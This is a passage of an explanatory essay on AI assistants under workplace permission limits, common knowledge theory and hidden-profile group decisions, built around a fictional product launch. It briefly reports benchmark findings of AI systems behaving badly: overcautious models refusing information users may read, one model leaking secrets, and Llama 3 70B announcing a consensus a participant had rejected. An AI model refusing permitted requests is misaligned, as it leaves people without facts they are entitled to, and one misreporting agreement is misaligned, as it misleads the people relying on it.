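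However, the audience rule does not help the three colleagues in the original example, because each asked alone in a private chat. Ben could read every document behind the answer he received, so that answer already met the rule.

### Models trained on a company's documents

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own documents. Filtering the search no longer protects those documents, because the model may have learned from all of them and could repeat or paraphrase any of them to anyone. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose letting people use the model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data.

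They use a graph to work out which models meet this condition. Each point on one side is a document, and each point on the other is a person or a group, such as a mailing list. A line connects a person to a document if the document's access control list includes that person. A permissible model corresponds to a biclique, a set of people and a set of documents in which every person has a line to every document.

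The launch graph has six lines. Three connect the three people to the plan, and the other three connect each person to a document that no one else can open. The table shows some possible training sets.

| Training documents | Permitted users | Share of people | Share of documents | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Ana, Ben, Chloe | 100% | 25% | 3 |
| Plan and failed test | Ana | 33% | 50% | 2 |
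| Plan and customer promises | Ben | 33% | 50% | 2 |
| Plan and budget freeze | Chloe | 33% | 50% | 2 |
| All four | Nobody | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Bhatt and colleagues call the share of people who can use a model "entity coverage" and the share of documents it can learn from "document coverage". Increasing one tends to reduce the other. A model for the whole company can learn only from documents that everyone there may read. Building a separate model for every employee would avoid this limit but cost far too much.

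If an administrator names the intended users, the software can keep only the documents that all of those users may read. Otherwise, it needs to balance the two kinds of coverage. One option is to find the biclique with the most lines, which in the launch example gives the model trained only on the plan. In a large company this could take far too long, because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large graph.

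As a shortcut, Bhatt and colleagues take the people on each distinct access control list as a possible set of users and collect every document that all of them may read. They then add anyone else who may read all those documents, and keep the combination with the most lines. This works best when a few lists govern many files, which they say is common in companies. Microsoft uses an early version of the method in its Copilot Tuning product.

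Counting lines treats all documents as equally important. The plan has the highest count, but a model trained only on the plan would have no information about any obstacle to the launch. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that future versions of the method could give more weight to important users or documents. If the company gave the test report enough weight, the method would choose a model trained on it, but only Ana could use that model.

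### When the model has to keep the secret

Copilot's filter keeps restricted text away from the model. But an assistant that coordinates a team may need information from one person to help another, so the model itself has to decide what to pass on. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this situation.

Each user i has a private context Cᵢ, a level of authority pᵢ and a utility Uᵢ, a number for how well an action serves that user. The utility takes account of whether the task succeeds, whether private information stays private and whether the user's preferences are met. There is also a shared context, C_share, such as a team calendar, which authorised participants can see. The assistant chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

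w₁U₁(a; C₁, p₁) + w₂U₂(a; C₂, p₂) + … + w_N·U_N(a; C_N, p_N)

where each weight w is the priority of that user. It may choose only from the actions that a policy allows, given the shared context. The policy sets two hard limits. One is about authority: the assistant may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior. The other is the access constraint, under which information from a private context may go only to people the policy authorises.

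In each turn, users write to the assistant in private sessions, and the assistant reads all their new messages and the shared context. It then decides what to add to the shared context and sends each user a separate update.

In the launch example, Ana might tell the assistant about the failed test and Chloe might mention the freeze. The assistant could then work out that 1 March is impossible, which none of the three could do alone. But the access constraint stops it from telling Ben either fact. If it only advises him to wait, he may guess that there is a problem, and if it says nothing, he will keep promising customers a March launch. The formula has no separate term for whether the three users share the same understanding, so shared understanding counts only if it improves the result for one of them.

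Yang and colleagues turned the model into a set of tests called Muses-Bench and ran 26 language models on it. In the access-control test, the language model guards confidential information such as a salary database. A human resources director may ask for the total salary bill, but an engineer may not, and some of the simulated users lie about their authority. The privacy score measures how well the language model avoids unauthorised disclosures, and the utility score how well it serves people entitled to an answer. In the coordination test, the language model has to find a meeting time for several people who might not reveal all their constraints at once. The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the language models.

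| Model | Privacy | Utility | Meetings scheduled successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 87.4 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3 | 86.6 | 22.9 |

These seven include the highest and lowest of all 26 scores on each measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most helpful to authorised users and the worst at protecting secrets, while GPT-5.2 never leaked anything but often failed people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did well on both, so a model can protect secrets and still be helpful. Low utility matters to a group because members miss facts that their permissions allow them to see. An overcautious assistant might refuse to give Ana the test report she is allowed to read, and then nobody would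 hear about the failure.

Most models protected private information less well as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Scheduling was harder when people disclosed only part of their availability at first. GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2% of the time with full disclosure and 75.0% with partial disclosure. Success also fell as groups grew. Llama 3 70B often settled on a time before asking for everyone's availability, and once announced a consensus although a participant had said the time didn't suit them.

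Another language model simulated the users in both tests, and the scheduling results depended on which model did so. Even so, the privacy scores are a good argument for Copilot's design, in which the model can't reveal a document because it never receives it. Yang and colleagues also favour authorisation checks outside the model.

### What happens when assistants built for one person involve others

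The problems in Muses-Bench also appear in other research. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found 118 distinct cases in which an assistant designed around one user created a risk by involving someone else. Thirty-one of the cases arose in companies or other organisations. The risks fell into five groups: mistakes about who was speaking or whose turn it was, information reaching the wrong person, failures to coordinate, confusion over authority, and disruption of social relationships.

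Assistants disclosed information they should have kept private and withheld information they could legitimately have shared. In coordination tasks, some assistants didn't contact everyone who had relevant information, or stopped asking too early. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 cases (27.1%). For coordination, the only tested response was a system in which an assistant notices that it lacks some context and asks another person's assistant for it, subject to disclosure rules. In the launch example, Ben's assistant could ask Chloe's whether anything in the budget affects the date.

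The review can't show how common these problems are, because it counts what researchers have studied. It also focuses on risks, so it doesn't weigh them against the benefits of shared assistants. Most of its cases involve a failure, such as a leak or a bad plan, whereas in Ana, Ben and Chloe's private chats, every permission works as intended and the three still end up with different understandings.

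### The case for limits, and what an assistant adds

Companies have strong reasons to set permission limits. They hold salary records, medical details and plans for mergers, and an assistant that repeated these to anyone who asked would do serious harm. Privacy laws restrict the use of personal data, and rules against insider trading can require a firm to keep sensitive financial news from most of its staff. Microsoft also recommends giving people "just enough access", which limits how far an intruder can get with one stolen account.

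The open rule might even reduce the information available to share. An engineer who expected the assistant to quote her test report to the sales team might write it more vaguely, or give the bad news by phone. Many companies might not use an assistant that ignored permissions. Bhatt and colleagues say that business groups see the risk of leaks as a significant barrier to adopting AI tools.

Copilot also uses the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365, so it doesn't block Ben from anything he could otherwise have opened. Companies have long dealt with divided information through meetings and sign-offs, where finance and engineering each speak for themselves.

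These arguments are enough for most companies to reject the open rule, but they don't justify every restriction. Bhatt and colleagues note that access control lists can contain mistakes, and perhaps Ben can't open the test report only because nobody thought to add him. The arguments justify withholding a document, which is different from giving an answer without indicating its limits.

Copilot's answer is fluent and looks complete, whereas a search by hand would have reminded Ben which folders he had covered. Copilot cites the files it used, but the citations don't show him which files it couldn't open. A colleague in sales who gave him the same facts would probably add that he should check with finance.

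Ben may then conclude that a budget problem is unlikely because the answer doesn't mention one. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, and believes that an assistant with access to the company's files would mention it nine times out of ten. On those assumptions, an answer that mentions no problem should lower his estimate to about 4% (0.3 × 0.1, divided by 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7). But his assistant can't open Chloe's memo and would have given him the same answer with or without a freeze, so his estimate should have stayed at 30%. His arithmetic is correct, and his only mistake is about which files the assistant could search.

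## What does a group lose when its members cannot tell what the others have been told?

Even if the assistant left nothing out, its users could have trouble acting together. Suppose the budget freeze is over, engineering has repaired the fault, and the product has a new launch date. On the morning of the launch, Ana is due to release the product and Ben is due to start the sales campaign. One final test remains, the evening before. If the product passes and both go ahead, each gains 4. If only one goes ahead, that person loses 6, because customers either can't buy the product or haven't heard of it. Anyone who goes ahead after the product fails the test also loses 6. Anyone who holds back gets 0.

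Say Ana knows that the product passed and thinks Ben will go ahead with probability p. On average, going ahead is worth this much to her:

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

She therefore needs to be at least 60% confident that Ben will go ahead, and he needs the same confidence in her. Suppose the assistant privately tells each of them that the product passed, but neither knows whether it told the other. Ben won't start a campaign unless he has heard the result. If Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that he has, going ahead is worth −1 to her, so she holds. Ben reasons the same way and also holds. Neither launches, even though both know the product is ready and both would gain from launching. If they put the chance at 90%, going ahead is worth 3 and both can launch. But if each expects the other to hold regardless, holding is still the right choice for both.

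At 0.5, each of them misses out on a gain of 4, even though they know the facts about the product and lack information only about each other.

### What makes something common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) with the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. Lewis wanted to explain how people can follow conventions, such as driving on the right, without having agreed to them. On his account, drivers keep right because each expects the others to and prefers to keep right as long as the others do, and all of this is common knowledge among them.

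Lewis looked for a situation that would justify every thought on the endless list drivers could have about each other, though he didn't think they work through the list. Everyone must have reason to believe that the situation holds. The situation must also give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it holds, and reason to believe the fact in question. A manager creates such a situation by reading out the test result with Ana and Ben in the room. Both know that the manager read it out, both can see that the other heard it, and both learn from it that the product passed.

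The economist Robert Aumann gave common knowledge a mathematical form in 1976, in the same paper as his theorem about when people can agree to disagree. His model lists all possible states of the world and, for each person, groups together the states that person can't tell apart. This grouping is the person's partition. A person knows a fact if it is true in every state they can't rule out.

Suppose only Ana hears the result from the assistant. If the product passed, she emails Ben and he replies, but either email may get lost. There are four possible states: the product failed, it passed but Ana's email was lost, it passed but Ben's reply was lost, or it passed and both emails arrived.

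| State | What happened | States Ana can't rule out | States Ben can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product failed and Ana sent nothing | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | It passed, but Ana's email got lost | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | It passed and Ben got the email, but his reply got lost | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | It passed and both emails arrived | 4 | 3, 4 |

If both emails arrived, the true state is 4. Ana and Ben both know that the product passed. Ana knows that Ben knows because she has his reply, and Ben knows that Ana knows because she told him. But Ben can't rule out state 3, in which Ana is still waiting for his reply and doesn't know whether he heard. So he doesn't know that she knows that he knows.

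Aumann's definition gives a quick test for the whole endless list. The test starts with the true state, adds every state that someone can't rule out, then adds every state that someone couldn't rule out in those states, and continues until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in all the collected states. Starting from state 4, Ben's doubt adds state 3, Ana's doubt in state 3 adds state 2, and Ben's doubt in state 2 adds state 1, where the product failed. The pass is therefore not common knowledge, even though every email arrived. If the manager instead announces the result to both of them, there are only two states, "passed" and "failed", and both people can tell them apart, so the test adds no states and the pass is common knowledge.

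### Why more messages don't help

Ana could send a third email saying she got Ben's reply. That would settle Ben's doubt, but then Ana wouldn't know whether the third email had arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of emails is enough.

They begin with an old puzzle about two generals camped on separate hills above an enemy. The generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, who might be captured. They have no prior plan to attack, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

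Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough for the generals to attack, and take the smallest such number. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack even if the message never reached him. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. That leaves only zero, and with no messages there is no plan to attack. So any method that prevents the generals from attacking separately also prevents them from attacking together.

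Halpern and Moses then prove more generally that where messages can always fail, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway. People who share a reliable clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock, but they can't get common knowledge of a test result by email. They also show that when a fact becomes common knowledge, it does so for the whole group at the same moment.

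Another puzzle in the same paper shows that announcing what everyone already knows can let people work out something new. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was the muddy one, and said yes. So she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes.

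As with the class whose instructor was late, the father's statement only told each child something about what the other knew. Until then, Alice hadn't known that Bob could see a muddy forehead, because she didn't know whether hers was muddy. If their father had told each child separately, without the other noticing, it would have been "of no help at all".

### When almost common knowledge fails

Unlike the generals, who insist on certainty, Ana and Ben need only 60% confidence. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that even a long run of successful emails may not give them that much.

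In a version with Ana and Ben, Ana's computer automatically sends Ben's a message if the product passes. Ben's computer confirms it, Ana's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange lasts about 100 messages on average. When it stops, each person's screen shows how many messages their own computer sent. The product has a 51% chance of failing, to match the odds in the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*.

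If Ben's screen shows 0, either the product failed or Ana's first message got lost. Failure is about 100 times as likely, so he holds.

If Ana's screen shows 1, the product passed but she received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and Ben's confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance (99% × 1%). So there is a 50.3% chance that Ben's screen shows 0 and he is holding. Ana can't be more than 49.7% confident that he will launch, so she holds.

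If Ben's screen shows 1, his last message is again slightly more likely than not to have been lost. In that case Ana's screen shows 1, and she is holding, so he holds too. The same argument works for any other number. If both reason this way, they never launch, even after a thousand messages have arrived.

They would do much better with a single email and no confirmations, even though they would have fewer levels of knowledge about each other. After sending the email, Ana would be 99% confident that Ben had the news, and Ben would know that Ana had it. If each expected the other to act on the news, both would launch.

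The number of levels is therefore a poor guide to whether a group can act. With the single email, Ana and Ben are each confident enough that the other will launch, and each can expect the other to be that confident. With the automatic confirmations, a person who gets no further reply must always think it more likely that the other is one step behind. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet formalized the first situation as common p-belief: everyone believes something with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, notes that when p is close to 1, common p-belief supports roughly the same behaviour as common knowledge.

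The launch at 0.9 also depends on common p-belief. For example, it works if Ana and Ben both know that the assistant passes test results to each of them nine times out of ten. If Ana thinks Ben has probably heard the results, but suspects that he doubts whether she has, she should be less confident that he will launch.

### How people actually decide

In experiments, people cooperate much more when they have common knowledge, but they also cooperate without it. The second finding partly supports the objection that nobody thinks through who knows what at every level. People lose track after a few rounds of "she knows that he knows", and colleagues arrange launches by email every day.

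Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested this with an online market game in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*. They paired people as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with the other, the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more if conditions were good and both chose it. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part in four experiments.

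The researchers varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. One group knew that conditions were good but not whether their partner knew. A second group also knew that their partner knew, and a third knew as well that their partner knew that they knew. A messenger brought the news to these three groups, while a loudspeaker announced it to everyone in the fourth.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas says that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* puts the figures at about 10%, just under half and about 90%. Rubinstein's argument doesn't describe these players well, because in both accounts about half of them took the risk with only a level or two of knowledge about their partner.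 But many of those who had held back took the risk when the information came over the loudspeaker, although the announcement contained nothing new about the market.

In that game, players heard exactly what their partners knew. People usually have to work out what others know, and Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet found in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) that they do this badly. In their game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. A colleague who arrives before 9:00 can go to the canteen for coffee, but one who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. They do best if both go to the canteen, almost as well if both go to the office, and very badly if they split up.

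The only plan that never fails is for both players always to go to the office, even though going to the canteen at 8:30 feels safe because the other person will arrive by 8:40 at the latest. Suppose both instead go to the canteen when they arrive before 8:50 and to the office otherwise. They will split up if one arrives at 8:40 and the other at 8:50. If they move the cut-off to 8:30, they will split up when one arrives at 8:20 and the other at 8:30.

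In the main experiment, 680 people recruited online began with $10 each and played up to ten rounds, losing a little money when they coordinated and a lot when they didn't. If both players had always gone to the office and said they were certain the other would too, each would have kept $9.80. They kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Most players went to the canteen if they arrived before about 8:50, and most were very confident if they arrived at 8:30 or earlier. Students of artificial intelligence, who played a longer version with more starting money, did better but made the same mistake.

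The players were less foolish than their losses suggest. The fine for splitting up grew with the confidence a player had stated, up to $9.21 in a single round, so a few overconfident answers could use up the money. One careful player couldn't prevent the losses either, because if your partner goes to the canteen at 8:30, you lose by going to the office. Bolander and colleagues accept that some players may have understood the problem but assumed that their partner didn't. Still, in follow-up questions and interviews, players said that coordination was guaranteed when it wasn't.

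If people can't follow the endless list, they need another way to recognise common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that they notice when an event is public and infer the rest, which is close to Lewis's idea. In one of their studies, 57 people watched cartoons in which two library guards, Sally and Edward, see a student spill coffee. In one version the guards stand in the open and each sees that the other has seen the spill, while in another, bookshelves hide them from each other.

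The viewers then read a sentence with 18 levels of "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes", which nobody could be expected to follow. When the spill was public, 89.5% agreed that Edward would be justified in believing it. When the guards couldn't see each other, 17.5% agreed, although every viewer should have rejected it. An earlier study with written stories found a smaller gap, with 63.3% agreeing after public events and 23.3% agreeing when only one character knew what the other knew. People make the right inference from public events most of the time, but some also make it when nothing public has happened. Two of the three researchers made this kind of error when designing the video study, and the third spotted it.

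### Rituals, broadcasts and a soap opera

In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argues that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts exist partly to help people coordinate by making information public. A letter to every household could tell people who rules them, but at a coronation each person also sees that everyone else has seen it. This matters if people are more willing to support a ruler whom others support.

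Chwe explains several features of rituals in this way. When people sit in a circle facing inwards, as in some American city halls, everyone can check that the others are paying attention. If a speaker repeats a phrase, listeners can be more confident that others have heard it. In a group dance, everyone can see at once if someone isn't following.

Chwe makes a similar argument about advertising. Some products, such as a film that friends will want to talk about, are worth more to a buyer if other people buy them too. Their advertisers want viewers to know that many others are watching. He reports that most advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, are for such products. He also finds that popular programmes can charge advertisers more per viewer, and that companies selling these products are willing to pay the higher price. Advertisers could have other reasons to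 pay more for a large audience, so his statistical analysis also includes viewers' demographics and how many people a campaign reaches over four weeks.

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, tested whether publicity itself changes what people do. Evidence from prices and customs can't show this, because a public message usually also reaches more people than a private one. With UNESCO, Arias produced a 57-minute radio soap opera against domestic violence. The loudspeaker in San Bartolomé Quialana, a small town in southern Mexico, broadcast it, but hills kept the sound from reaching some homes. Arias invited a random selection of households outside the loudspeaker's reach to listen to the same programme privately on CD. Within its reach, he invited some households to listen together at a meeting.

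He then surveyed 340 people. The CD had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The broadcast reduced acceptance of violence against women and increased support for gender equality, even among people who hadn't been invited to the meeting. It also made people more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline. Listeners often heard claims about what the town believed, such as that its citizens think beating women is wrong. People who heard these claims on their own showed no detectable change in attitude, perhaps because they had no sign that their neighbours had heard them too.

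This is unusually direct evidence that the same words can have different effects in public and in private. But it comes from one town, and only 59 of the people surveyed were in the CD group, so Arias could have missed a small effect. Hills, rather than random assignment, determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so although Arias found that the two areas had similar residents, they could still have differed in ways he didn't measure.

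### When public information does harm

Public information also has a drawback, which Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin describe in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, people want to be right but also want to match what others do, as investors do when they guess where a price is heading. Each person has a private estimate, and everyone sees the same public one. Because the public estimate also helps people predict what others will do, they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and if it is wrong, it pulls everyone in the same direction.

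The weight that each person gives the public estimate is

α / (α + β(1 − r))

Here α and β are the precisions of the public and private estimates (1 divided by the average squared error), and r is how much people care about matching others, from 0 to 1. Someone who cares only about the truth has an r of 0 and uses a weight of α / (α + β).

Suppose each employee of a large company estimates how many weeks a repair will take. Their private estimates are typically wrong by about one week, so the average squared error is 1 and β is 1. The public estimate is typically wrong by about two weeks, so its average squared error is 4 and α is 0.25. If r is 0.75, people give the public estimate a weight of one half.

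| What people use | Weight on the public estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimate only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both, caring only about the truth | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Both, also trying to match others | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The public estimate would make everyone more accurate if they gave it the right weight. But because people also want to match each other, they rely on it too much and end up further from the truth than if nobody had published it. Errors in the private estimates fall on both sides of the right answer, so some people allow too much time for the repair and others too little. An error in the public estimate shifts everyone's plans in the same direction.

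Some economists took the result as an argument against openness by central banks. Lars Svensson replied in a 2006 comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro-Transparency, Not Con*. He showed that making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if r is above one half and α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times β. The factor multiplying β is never more than one eighth, so the public estimate has to be less than one eighth as precise as the private ones. Svensson thought this unlikely for a central bank, which puts great effort into its forecasts. He also showed that a public estimate at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

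In the repair example, the public estimate is a quarter as precise as the private ones. Making it slightly more precise would therefore help, but withdrawing it would help more. Publishing it would be better than withdrawing it if it were more than half as precise as the private estimates. If it were equally precise, the average squared error would fall to 0.68.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of publicity for Ana and Ben. In it, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so the group as a whole gains nothing when its members agree. But acting together in the launch is worth 4 to each of them, so a group like theirs could accept some loss of accuracy in return for being able to act at all.

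### What a private answer can't do

Halpern and Moses, drawing on the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, describe two ways a group can come to have common knowledge. People can be present together when something happens, or they can belong to a community whose members all know it, as licensed drivers all know what a red light means. An assistant that privately tailors its answers to each user provides neither condition, even when the answers happen to be identical.

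If Ana knows that the assistant's answers depend on the user, her confidence in Ben could fall from nearly 1 to 0.5, and she would hold back from a launch that both are ready for. A conversation that both can see would solve this problem.

Ana may also make the opposite mistake. The canteen players were wrongly sure of each other, and the people who read only one side of the school merger debate expected most others to decide as they had. None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, but someone who treats the assistant's answer like a company announcement could easily go ahead alone and lose 6.

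The assistant would avoid both mistakes by giving everyone the same answer and telling them that it had. But this could lead to Morris and Shin's problem if the assistant is much less reliable than its users' own knowledge. If it misreads the test report and tells the whole company that the product passed, Ana may trust the announcement over her own doubts, partly because she expects Ben to act on it.

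## How do teams fare when each member holds part of the information?

A group can act well without everyone having the same information. Most teams divide their knowledge on purpose because nobody has time to learn all of it. Some do this very well, but others make decisions that any member would have rejected if they had seen all the facts.

### When divided knowledge works

In the 1980s the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied the navigation team of a US Navy ship, which he later described in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Close to land, the team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their compass bearings by telephone. A recorder wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart and took the point where the lines crossed as the ship's position.

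The sailor on the left couldn't see the landmarks on the right, and neither could see the chart. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, because the calculation was spread across several people and their instruments. As Han (2026) notes in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, researchers in this tradition treat a chart or a log as part of the thinking, not just a record of its results. The plotter could also use the chart to catch mistakes, because three bearings should give lines that nearly meet at a point, and a large triangle meant something was wrong.

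The psychologist Daniel Wegner described a similar division of memory, which he called transactive memory. In many couples, one partner remembers the birthdays and the other knows when the car needs a service. Neither has to learn the other's facts, as long as each knows whom to ask. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1991, dating couples remembered more together than pairs of strangers did. But when the researchers told each partner which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, probably because the instructions conflicted with how they already divided the remembering.

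Familiarity can help larger groups too. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked three-person groups to identify the right suspect in a case. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when each member held clues that nobody else had. The researchers attribute the latter result to the familiar members' habit of pooling information.

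Dividing knowledge among a team seems to work when people know who is responsible for what, can see enough of each other's work to notice a gap, and have a quick way to ask. Ana, Ben and Chloe know each other's jobs and can send a message at any time, but they can't see each other's conversations with the assistant. On the ship, a missing bearing showed up as a missing line on the chart. Ben's answer doesn't show that the budget freeze was left out, so he has no particular reason to ask Chloe about it.

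### The hidden profile

In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone has point to the wrong option, and members can identify the best one only by combining facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who had read everything.

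In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones. To make B look better, the researchers gave each member all four of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. The four members still had all the information between them and could have reconstructed A's full profile by talking. In a third version, half the members read sheets that favoured B and half read sheets that favoured C.

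| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Groups choosing A | Groups choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% | 11% |
| Partial information favouring B | 25% | 24% | 71% |
| Partial information, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 12% | 53% |

Discussion made little difference to the groups with partial information. In the version that favoured B, the share of members who preferred B even rose, from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't lead groups to choose A. In 31 groups across all three versions, at least three members agreed on a candidate beforehand, and 30 of those groups chose that candidate.

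Stasser and Titus told all the students that others in their group might have read different information, but this general warning was not enough to make most groups pool what they knew. The students had to hand in their sheets before the discussion, so forgetting may have contributed.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same pattern in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information.

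### The launch as a hidden profile

The launch becomes a hidden profile if Ana assumes the company can pay for a repair and Chloe assumes the product already works.

| Person | Documents | Sensible conclusion from these alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Plan, failed test | Pay for a quick repair and launch on 1 March |
| Ben | Plan, customer promises | Launch on 1 March |
| Chloe | Plan, budget freeze | Launch on 1 March, because a finished product needs no new money |
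| All three together | All four | Postpone, because there is no money for the repair |

Each of them arrives at the meeting in favour of 1 March. If they begin with a show of hands, they will agree at once and may see nothing left to discuss.

Dividing information doesn't always lead a group to the wrong choice. Stasser and Titus point out that if each member's share resembles the whole, everyone will prefer the right option from the start, and discussion can only strengthen that preference. The risk arises when the shared facts are misleading. Permissions might make that more common at work, because companies often circulate plans and announcements widely while restricting failed tests and budget decisions. The documents that everyone can open would then be more optimistic than the rest. This is only a guess, and we can't tell from laboratory tasks how often shared facts mislead real groups,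 because researchers design the tasks so that they do.

### Why groups miss the answer

One explanation is that people are more likely to hear a fact if several of them know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a chance p of mentioning it, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 50%, the planned date, which all three know, comes up 87.5% of the time. The failed test comes up 50% of the time because only Ana can mention it. The freeze also comes up 50% of the time. The group needs both facts to see that 1 March is impossible, and both come up only 25% of the time.

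Shared facts also gain weight once someone has mentioned them, because others can confirm them. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence that such confirmation makes a fact seem more accurate and more relevant. If Ben mentions the launch date, Ana and Chloe can both say that the assistant told them the same, so the date seems to have three sources even though all three answers came from one plan.

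What groups discuss fits this explanation. Across the 65 studies in the meta-analysis, Han reports, groups discussed substantially more shared than unshared information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same in three-person groups trying to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The amount of unshared information these groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions, but the amount of shared information did not.

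The other explanation is that people defend their first preference. They scrutinize facts that contradict it more closely, so they find more faults in them. To test this without group discussion, Faulmüller and colleagues had students choose among three candidates for a professorship. Some read one list of facts, stated a preference and then received two more lists, which completed the information. Only 25% of them chose the best candidate. Of the students who received all three lists at once and chose once, 78% did. Both groups had every fact in writing, so unmentioned facts can't explain the difference.

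In the same experiment, one of the 15 real groups with a hidden profile found the best candidate (7%), compared with 25% of the individuals who had stated a preference first. This difference could be due to chance. Individual stubbornness may therefore explain much of the groups' failure, but the experiment had only 16 to 18 individuals in each condition, too few to measure exactly how much.

If this is right, Ana, Ben and Chloe could mention every fact and still choose badly. If the assistant ended Ben's answer with "Yes, you can launch on 1 March," he would hear about the freeze as an objection to a conclusion he had already reached, and might assume that finance would make an exception. An assistant that listed the facts without a verdict would leave him in a position closer to that of the students who saw everything before choosing. However, Faulmüller and colleagues studied preferences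 that people had formed themselves, and people may give up an assistant's verdict more easily.

### Groups of language models

Researchers can separate the two explanations more easily with language models, because they can force a model to disclose what it knows. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave hidden profiles to groups of AI agents. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City. One also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, much as the failed test and the budget freeze rule out 1 March.

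Across 15 models, groups with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the information. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. People who tried three of the tasks had the same difficulty. After discussion, 38.5% of them chose correctly, compared with 60.4% of those who had all the facts.

Li and colleagues then made each agent reveal everything it knew in its first message. On a set of 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so they had failed earlier because the facts didn't get into the discussion. By contrast, most of the students in Faulmüller and colleagues' study kept their first choice even when they had all the facts.

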